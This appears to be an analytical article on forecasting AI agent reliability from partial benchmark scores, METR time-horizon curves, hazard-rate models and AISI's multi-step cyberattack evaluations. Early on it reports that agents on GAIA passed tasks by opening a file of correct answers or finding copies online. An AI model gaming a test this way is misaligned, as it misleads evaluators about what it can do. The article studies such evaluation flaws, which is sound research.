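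Some repeated failures result from flaws in the benchmark or the researchers' software. While checking their software, the Princeton researchers found that the agent had failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because a component was missing. On τ-bench, they excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Agents can also succeed repeatedly without solving the tasks. On GAIA, they could open a file that contained the correct answers or find copies online, until the researchers blocked these routes.

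Flawed tests are harder to rule out when a model writes the tasks. Shi and colleagues accepted a task only if its reference solution passed every check and the untouched starting state did not. This proves that the task has a solution, but the checks might still reject other correct solutions.

Different models often fail the same tasks. The ten agents in *PaperBenchX* achieved 80 full reproductions between them. If each agent's successes had been spread randomly across the 93 papers, about 38 papers would have had no full reproduction, but 71 had none. Half of the other 22 were fully reproduced by only one or two agents each. The 71 papers may demand skills that all current agents lack, or their criteria may be unusually strict.

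This matters for the forecast claim because a lower slip rate has little effect on tasks that the model fails every time. The model can complete those tasks only after it gains the missing skill or understands the instructions better. If it lacks different skills for different tasks, the benchmark average may rise gradually, even if the model goes suddenly from always failing each task to often completing it.

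### How partial credit misleads

Easy checks can dominate a partial score. Suppose a task asks for a spreadsheet of monthly sales, with eight checks on the file's name, columns and format, and two on the figures. If all ten checks count equally, an agent that invents all the figures can still score 80%. If the two checks on figures carry half the total weight, the same file scores 50%. The score depends partly on the weights the evaluator chooses, so 80% on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 80% on another.

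The number of checks also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work. One wrong exchange rate might fail a single check on the total, or twelve checks on the monthly figures, so Shi and colleagues warn against treating their 89.4% as an alternative measure of success.

An agent can also earn substantial credit without producing the task's main result. In one *PaperBenchX* task, agents had to simulate an eight-element smartphone antenna. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both ran working simulations and reproduced several secondary measurements, but neither reproduced the paper's central result, which concerned how well four of the antenna's ports were matched to the signal.

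The last requirements of a task may be the hardest. On average, the ten agents scored 63% on setting up the scientific model, 62% on running it, and 43% on validation, which means analysing the results and showing that they support the paper's claim. The 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both the set-up and the run averaged 58% on validation, and only 53 of them (17%) counted as full reproductions. An agent that has earned most of the marks for a task may therefore have done the easier part of it.

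Early mistakes probably explain some of these low validation scores, since an agent can't confirm a result with a faulty simulation. Even so, the scores show why a forecaster can't assume that going from 80% to 100% will take only a quarter of the effort it took to reach 80%.

A partial score can also hide how much harder longer tasks are to finish. Wu and colleagues divided their tasks by the number of steps people needed. GPT-5.4 got 70% of fields right on the shorter tasks and 66% on the longer ones, but it completed 16% of the shorter tasks and 7% of the longer ones.

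### What partial credit is good for

Full completion rates give almost no information about models that never finish a task. Five of the eight agents on *OS-Marathon* completed no tasks, and an agent from the company UiPath, running on Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 0.56%. But the UiPath agent got 31.9% of fields right, compared with 9.9% for GPT-5.4 mini and between 3.5% and 6.7% for the other four agents that completed none. Evaluators of simulated cyberattacks count completed steps for the same reason.

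A small lead in partial credit may not carry over to complete items. GPT-5.4 nano got 3.65% of fields right and UI-TARS, an open model, got 3.50%, but UI-TARS got more complete items right (3.89% compared with 2.86%). Both models scored near the bottom, and these scores don't establish which is better.

Partial scores can also distinguish models that complete the same number of tasks. Four agents on *PaperBenchX* each fully reproduced seven papers, but their average scores ranged from 40.8% to 52.5%. Ranking agents by average score or by number of full reproductions gave the same top four, in the same order. Average scores were therefore a useful guide to which models were stronger, though they greatly overstated how often any of them fully reproduced a paper.

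For developers, subtask scores may be most useful for showing where an agent fails. On a task about coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running the simulations but 41.9% for validation. Kimi K3 had the best score for setting up the model, 83.6%, but one of its simulations returned invalid numbers. Both attempts failed, but GPT-6 Astra needed to correct the physics of its result, while Kimi K3 needed to notice that its calculation had broken down.

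The same information could be useful in training. Shi and colleagues trained smaller models on 1,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful runs, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of command-line tasks, from 40.8% to 47.6%. They left out the 4,796 failed runs, more than half of which had missed only one or two checks. A developer who could identify the faulty step in those runs would have several times as much training material. However, rewarding the runs for the checks they passed could teach a model to stop before the hardest check.

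## Success rates against task length

In *OS-Marathon*, GPT-5.4 completed a smaller share of the longer tasks than of the shorter ones. With tasks of many lengths, researchers can plot success rate against task length without dividing any task into parts. The shape of the curve is indirect evidence about why long runs fail. If a long task is a chain of equally risky steps, success should fall as the product rule predicts.

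### METR's time horizon

Most of the data come from METR. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For each model, METR fits the curve

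$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and attributed this mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. More recent versions of the chart show it doubling about every four months.

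The horizons of the strongest models have become hard to measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so few were clearly too hard for the model. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about seven hours, mostly because of a handful of research-engineering problems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

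In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and weaker results on work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

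The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

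Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In November 2026, the commentator Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon on real internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. Part of the gap is due to METR timing people who are new to a task, since an expert who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of the time.

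### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If this rate is constant, success falls exponentially:

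$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the product rule applied to minutes of human time.

If a task is equivalent to two tasks of half its length in a row, doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 0.5², or 25%, of two-hour tasks and 0.25², or about 6%, of four-hour tasks.

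Solving the formula for the length that an agent completes with probability p gives

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 80% reliable on 19-minute tasks, 99% reliable on 52-second tasks, and 99.9% reliable on 5-second tasks.

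Ord plotted this curve against METR's results and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

The 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate (every 212 and 213 days), which both Ord's constant hazard and METR's curve can explain. If the hazard halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in that time. METR's curve gives the same result whenever β is the same for all models, so the matching trends don't favour Ord's explanation.

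The results for people fit a constant hazard less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. Their measured success at twelve hours was above 20%. Ord gives 12.5% and 6.25% as the predictions for six and twelve hours, which halves the success rate at each doubling instead of squaring it, so the departure from a constant hazard is larger than the paper suggests. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also points out that the data combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

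### A falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change with length. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37.

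With k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 25% and 6% under a constant hazard. On short tasks it does worse than under a constant hazard, completing 74% of 15-minute tasks instead of 84%.

Ord accepted that he had probably been wrong because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The value of k also changed little as models improved. The longer horizons came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard by the same factor at every task length.

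The data cannot confirm the suggestion in the title of Ord's post that agents become safer as they work. METR scored each run as a pass or a fail, and the fitted curve compares short tasks with long ones, not the early part of a run with the late part. A falling hazard means that agents complete more eight-hour tasks than one would expect from their results on one-hour tasks. One can infer that their last hours are safer than their first only by assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a typical one-hour task.

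Some risks don't grow with task length. If an agent misreads 10% of all instructions, even a one-minute task has at least a 10% chance of failure. A curve fitted as if all risk came from length will show a very high hazard in the first minute and a lower one afterwards, even if the agent's later errors occur at a constant rate.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. In an analysis from March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. If some tasks rated at eight hours really take two, agents will seem surprisingly good at eight-hour tasks, which flattens the curve and lowers k. A rough correction for this noise reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half and slightly raised its 80% horizon. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to six, compared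 with three under a constant hazard. The noise may account for much of the departure from a constant hazard, though probably not all. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

### Forecasts of reliable performance

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's and found that METR's fitted slightly better. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

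The table shows that curves with similar success rates on ordinary tasks can differ in which tasks they predict will be completed reliably. All three give 50% success at one hour, and the last two are equally steep at that point.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 24% |
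| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Doublings from 50% to 99% success on the same length | 6.1 | 10.2 | 8.0 |

For tasks between 15 minutes and four hours long, the last two curves differ by at most four percentage points, but their 99% horizons differ almost fivefold. The gap depends on how steep each curve is, and it reaches Ord's factor of twenty for the curves fitted to METR's data.

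If horizons double every four months and the curves keep their shape, going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes about 24 months with a constant hazard, 32 with METR's curve and 41 with the Weibull. The 99% horizons under the constant hazard and the Weibull differ by a factor of twenty, or 4.3 doublings, which changes the forecast date by about 17 months, or by 30 months if horizons double every seven months.

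The flatter curves also imply that success rises more slowly. If all steps are equally risky and their error rates halve every four months, whole-task success goes from 10% to 90% in about 18 months. With either of the flatter curves, it takes about 30 months. These figures are for average success across many tasks of the same length. Success on a single task could rise faster, because different tasks may become possible at different times.

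More data on easy tasks would narrow the range, but they are hard to get. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result, since one wrong answer key in a set of 100 tasks would limit even a perfect model to 99%.

Rare failures on easy tasks distort METR's time horizons. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had strictly improved. METR's curve can fit occasional failures on very easy tasks only by becoming shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

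METR then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the model's 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised its 80% horizon by up to 100%. It tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks it had left out of the fit. A version of METR's own curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which is further evidence that better models have longer horizons but similarly shaped curves. The Weibull curve did about as well as most of the others. Tests like these cover task lengths for which METR has plenty of data, so they are unlikely to settle what happens at 99% success.

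### Longer tasks may also be harder

Besides the chain, another mechanism may make success fall with length. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton suggests that a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard part, which decides the outcome. Bradley–Terry scores are ratings for contests such as chess, where the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds of winning. In Hilton's version, the contest is between a model and a task.

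Each side draws random numbers from the same distribution. A task draws $n_T$ numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and a model draws $n_M$. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since any of the numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}.$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to task length, this becomes METR's curve with β = 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour then completes 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, one quarter, matches the measured result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

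Hilton tested the prediction that β is about 1 by fitting METR's curve to results from 14 AI models. The values ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were slightly below 1, as expected if errors in the task lengths flatten the curve. For people, β was 0.56. Hilton acknowledges that his account leaves out failures on parts other than the hardest, while a constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors. In reply, Ord suggested treating a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the agent must pass. He described his own model as a first approximation and expected others to beat it.

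Success rates can fall exponentially with task length even if the model never slips at random. Suppose a model can always do 98% of the kinds of subtask that occur in software work and can never do the other 2%. If each task contains a random selection of these, the model completes $0.98^n$ of the tasks with n subtasks, or about half of those with 34. A 2% chance of a random slip on each subtask would produce the same curve, but here the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task. In this case, the horizon grows when the model learns more kinds of subtask, probably through training on similar work, and gains in software may not extend to fields where such training is scarce.

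A third approach, from Ududec's recorded talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, writes whole-task success as a product of conditional success rates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Ududec assumes grows as a power of task length. Ududec then adds separate adjustments for each model and task.

The adjustments address a flaw in METR's fit. When METR's curve overestimates one model on a task, it tends to overestimate certain other models too, and groups of tasks show similar shared errors. Ududec's version removed the shared errors among models but not those among tasks. He is unsure whether the remaining errors come from METR's selection of tasks or from something missing in his own statistical model. Either way, task length does not explain why some tasks are harder or easier together.

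*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty. The paper analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimates from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the hazard per minute were constant, an agent that completed 95% of 2-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

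*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found that the form of the curve matters little for comparing models. It fitted both an exponential curve and METR's to results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and the two produced similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, not a measurement of how models fail.

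### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Repeated runs of the same task distinguish between these accounts better than the average curve does. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares these results with what each account would predict for six runs per task. The prediction for Hilton's account assumes that the difficulty of a task's hardest part stays the same in every run.

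| Account | Always succeeds | Mixed results | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips at a constant hazard | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Missing skills, no slips | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Hardest part decides | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| GPT-5, measured | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |

Random slips at the same rate on every task clearly don't explain the results, although the average success rate is consistent with a constant hazard. Missing skills alone don't explain them either, since a third of the tasks had both successes and failures. The most likely explanation is that both contribute, but task difficulty matters more than chance. This agrees with the benchmark results in which most failures were on tasks the agent would probably fail again.

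The position of the first serious error would also help show whether a task is a chain of equally risky steps or depends on one hard part. If the steps are equally risky, the error should occur at different places on different runs, and a run that reaches the last hour without one should be as likely to make one then as in the first hour. If one hard part decides the outcome, repeated runs should go wrong at the same place. METR's pass-or-fail scores do not record where the first serious error occurs.

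Another test would start agents halfway through eight-hour tasks, from a correct state. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour and an agent completes 25% of the tasks from the beginning, it should complete about 50% from the middle. If one part of the task decides the outcome, the head start would raise the success rate a lot when that part is in the first half and almost not at all when it is in the second. The prepared state might itself affect the agent, as in milestone tests, so researchers would need to compare the agent's results from that state with its results from states it had reached by itself.

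Researchers could also lengthen a task without making any part of it harder, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. METR excludes most tasks of this kind from its suite. It does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. This makes the suite more realistic, but longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the curve cannot separate the effects of length and difficulty.

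### Declining accuracy within long runs

Two of the 2026 studies discussed earlier seem to contradict a falling hazard rate. One of them, *Beyond pass@1*, covers ten models and 23,392 runs. It claims that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer, which would mean a rising hazard rate. But its average success rate rises slightly between long and very long tasks. No hazard rate could produce that rise if the tasks differed only in length, because a longer task only adds chances to fail. The very long tasks were probably easier in some other way, so the comparison is weak evidence about length.

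*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* compares different parts of the same runs. Some of the fall in step accuracy it reports could come from runs that had already gone wrong. Even if the hazard does rise within runs, it can still fall from short tasks to long ones, because a collection of tasks includes easy and hard ones.

Suppose half of all tasks at every length are easy, with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes. In both groups, the hazard rises as the run goes on (a Weibull curve with k = 1.2). The last column extrapolates from the pooled result at one hour, assuming a constant hazard.

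| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Constant hazard from the one-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 20% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 hours | 88% | 3% | 45% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 0.02% | 37% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 50% | almost 0% | 25% | 1% |

The pooled success rate falls much more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, although each group has a rising hazard. At one hour, the hard tasks cause most of the failures. By four hours, agents already fail almost all the hard tasks, so those tasks can add few further failures, and the pooled rate falls by only half as many percentage points as the rate on the easy tasks. Ord likewise noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a constant hazard on every task could look like a falling one in the average.

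The pooled curve can therefore mislead someone who plans to extend one particular task. In the example, doubling the length from four to eight hours reduces success on an easy task from 74% to 50%, a larger fall than a constant hazard would give. Pooled success drops from 37% to 25%, which is a smaller fall than under a constant hazard. A firm that extends a four-hour job to eight hours should use the single-task comparison, while a forecaster estimating how many of the eight-hour tasks in a collection an agent can complete should use the pooled one.

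Task collections also differ in how serious a mistake is. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that very few are punishing and few require careful use of a limited resource. An agent that makes an early mistake on such tasks can often repair it and still pass. On work that allows no repairs, the same agent would probably have a higher hazard, and its success could fall faster with length than it does on METR's curve.

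## Forecasts from partial success, checked against later models

A curve of success against task length describes models that researchers have already tested. Checking whether partial success predicts how later models will perform requires partial scores from a time when no model could finish a task, followed by results from the next models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published both for a long computer-security task.

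### Sixteen steps out of 32

The task, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which completed the attack. In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete runs, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It then published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version (or *checkpoint*) of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

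| Model | Tokens allowed per run | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

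(For GPT-5.5, AISI had first reported 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.)

A forecaster who predicted from Opus 4.6's 16 steps that some model would soon complete the attack would have been right within about two months. But even the later checkpoint was not reliable, failing four of its ten runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The improvement between the two checkpoints is also uncertain, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

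### The forecast from average steps

Suppose that a run ends at the first failed step and that the agent passes every step with the same probability p. The average number of steps completed is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} p^i = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}.$$

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a 95.3% success rate per step and therefore a 22% chance of completing all 32 steps of the attack. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies a 97.6% success rate per step and a 46% chance of completing the attack.

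Both estimates are higher than the measured rates of 0% and 30%, but ten runs are too few to rule them out. A model with a true rate of 22% would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 46% would complete three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The spread of the runs is stronger evidence against equal, independent steps. With a 95.3% success rate per step, some runs would fail almost immediately and a third would get past step 22. But the best single run by any of the seven models in AISI's first study, which included Opus 4.6, completed 22 steps. If all ten runs behind Opus 4.6's average stopped at or before that point, equal, independent steps would have about a 2% chance of producing that result. A narrow spread suggests that the agent usually gets through the early steps and then reaches one or more bottlenecks.

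The results for Mythos Preview fit the same explanation. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. It may have got stuck in roughly the same part of the attack in most runs and finished whenever it got past that part. If every step were equally hard, the unfinished runs would average about 13 steps, though seven runs are too few to distinguish 13 from 18 with confidence.

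The later steps also take people longer. AISI estimated in its first study that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, including roughly six for the first 22 steps. That is about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The table shows how the forecast changes if the risk of failure at each step is proportional to the time a person needs for it.

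| Assumption | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Every step equally risky | 22% | 46% |
| Risk proportional to human time | 11% | 34% |
| Measured | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The estimates based on human time are closer to the results, but they don't explain the spread because they still imply that about a third of Opus 4.6's runs would get past step 22.

Without assumptions about where runs fail, a model's average number of steps completed only loosely limits its completion rate. A model averages 16 of the 32 steps if it fails every run at step 17, but also if it completes half of its runs and fails the rest at the first step. An average of 16 is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0 to 50%, and an average of 22 with any rate from 0 to 69%.

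The calculation also assumes that the steps come in a fixed order and that each failure is final. If an agent can do some steps out of order, a run with 16 completed steps did not necessarily fail at the 17th. Agents can also retry a failed step until they run out of tokens.

Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million increased Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 steps to 16. At the lower limit, the same formula gives a step success rate of 91.2% and a completion rate of 5%, so the model's apparent reliability per step depends partly on how many tokens AISI allows. In a separate analysis, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more, so an evaluator who set a lower limit would have concluded that the agents lacked the skill for those tasks.

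Larger budgets have diminishing returns, since AISI finds that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold increase. At that rate, it would need roughly another 400-fold increase in tokens beyond that to reach step 32, and a bottleneck step could still stop it. According to The Decoder, extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and very little when feedback is missing or late.

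### High scores on separate skills

AISI also tests security skills separately, in tasks at four levels of difficulty. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in some runs and GPT-5.4 in none, so scores on separate skills correctly indicated which models would complete the whole attack.

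Success rates on expert-level tasks were useless for calculating the completion rate. If the agent had succeeded at each of the 32 steps 73% of the time, it would have completed only about one run in 24,000, but AISI observed three in ten. Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert-level task, and the agent can retry them.

GPT-5.5's high scores on the longest separate tasks overstated how reliably it would complete the full 32-step attack. Six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours each. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth in every attempt without that limit. It failed seven of its ten runs on the full attack.

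Two models with similar scores on separate skills can also perform differently on the whole task. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tasks, according to The Decoder. On the 32-step attack, however, AISI found that it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the attack.

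Partial scores were a much weaker sign of coming success on AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models in the first study averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. For an average of 1.3, the equal-step formula gives a 2% chance of completing all seven. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. The first completions of Cooling Tower and The Last Ones came within weeks of each other, although a forecast based on partial scores would have put Cooling Tower's much later.

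AISI warns against applying either result directly to real networks. Its simulations have no active defenders and do not penalize agents for setting off alarms.

### Measuring very rare success

Several groups have developed methods to forecast success while it is still rare, and tested them on models they had held back. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked a model the same question until it had given r correct answers, usually one or two, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If this took K attempts, they estimated the success rate as r/K. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

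The researchers assumed that the success rate P rises with the number of parameters N according to $P = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, where c and α are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same kind of curve for single tokens. The researchers fitted this curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. For more detailed predictions, they fitted each question separately and used the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones.

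| Test | Predicted success | Measured success | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% | −0.05% |
| Programming, second model series | 4.402% | 4.279% | +2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | +1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | +19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the smallest of these errors. Even so, all four predictions are good, given that conventional tests would have provided almost no data. But the model whose performance the researchers predicted was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one used in the fit, and it still failed at least 94% of the time. The experiment shows how to forecast rare success from even rarer success, but not how to forecast reliable performance.

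On eight other tasks, models had to follow unusual patterns from a few examples. In five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows. In the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues could fit a different curve to these results afterwards but did not predict them.

They also prove that when the steps of a task each follow the formula but improve at different rates, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula would predict from its early growth. The faster-improving steps produce the early gains, and the step that improves most slowly eventually limits further growth.

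The invented example below has two steps. The forecaster sees only the first two whole-task results and extends the curve from there.

| Model size | Step A | Step B | Whole task | Forecast from first two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 37% | 0.01% | – |
| 10 | 14% | 45% | 6% | – |
| 100 | 61% | 53% | 32% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 60% | 53% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 66% | 64% | 92% |

Step A causes nearly all the failures at first and improves quickly, so whole-task success rises from one in 8,000 to 6%. The forecaster then expects the largest model to succeed 92% of the time, but it reaches 64% because step B now limits success. Scoring the steps separately would have revealed the problem.

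Success can also rise faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have more than one way to solve a problem. A method that rarely works in small models but improves quickly can overtake the one that produced the early successes. They fitted a curve based on this idea but acknowledge that they did not test whether the idea describes what happens inside the models.

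Their method is hard to apply to agents because it uses so many tokens. A hundred thousand runs of AISI's 32-step attack, at 100 million tokens each, would use ten trillion.

### Training a model early to see what comes later

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that did no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples of the task) to look for a predictive signal. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in a prompt, and more training examples lowered that scale further.

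The researchers measured a model's general ability by its loss and fitted the loss E at which performance begins to rise as

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where D is the number of training examples and k, α and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a prediction of how good a model would have to be before it could do the task without fine-tuning.

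The researchers tested the prediction on four benchmarks using the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the curve to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted starting point was within 0.1 units of loss of the actual one on all four benchmarks. They then left out the stronger versions to measure how early the prediction would have been possible. For MMLU and GSM8K, the school-maths benchmark, it worked with about a quarter of the training computation needed to reach the starting point. The other two benchmarks required about half. If the computation used to train leading models doubled every nine months, that would give 18 months' warning for MMLU and GSM8K and nine months' for the other two.

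The warning covers only when scores will begin to rise above chance, not when a model will be reliable. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with OpenAI's claim that it predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But OpenAI's smaller models could already do those tasks to some extent.

They also estimated that Llama 2's performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded only 0.16% of the time. Nobody can check the forecast without training a larger Llama 2 model on the same data.

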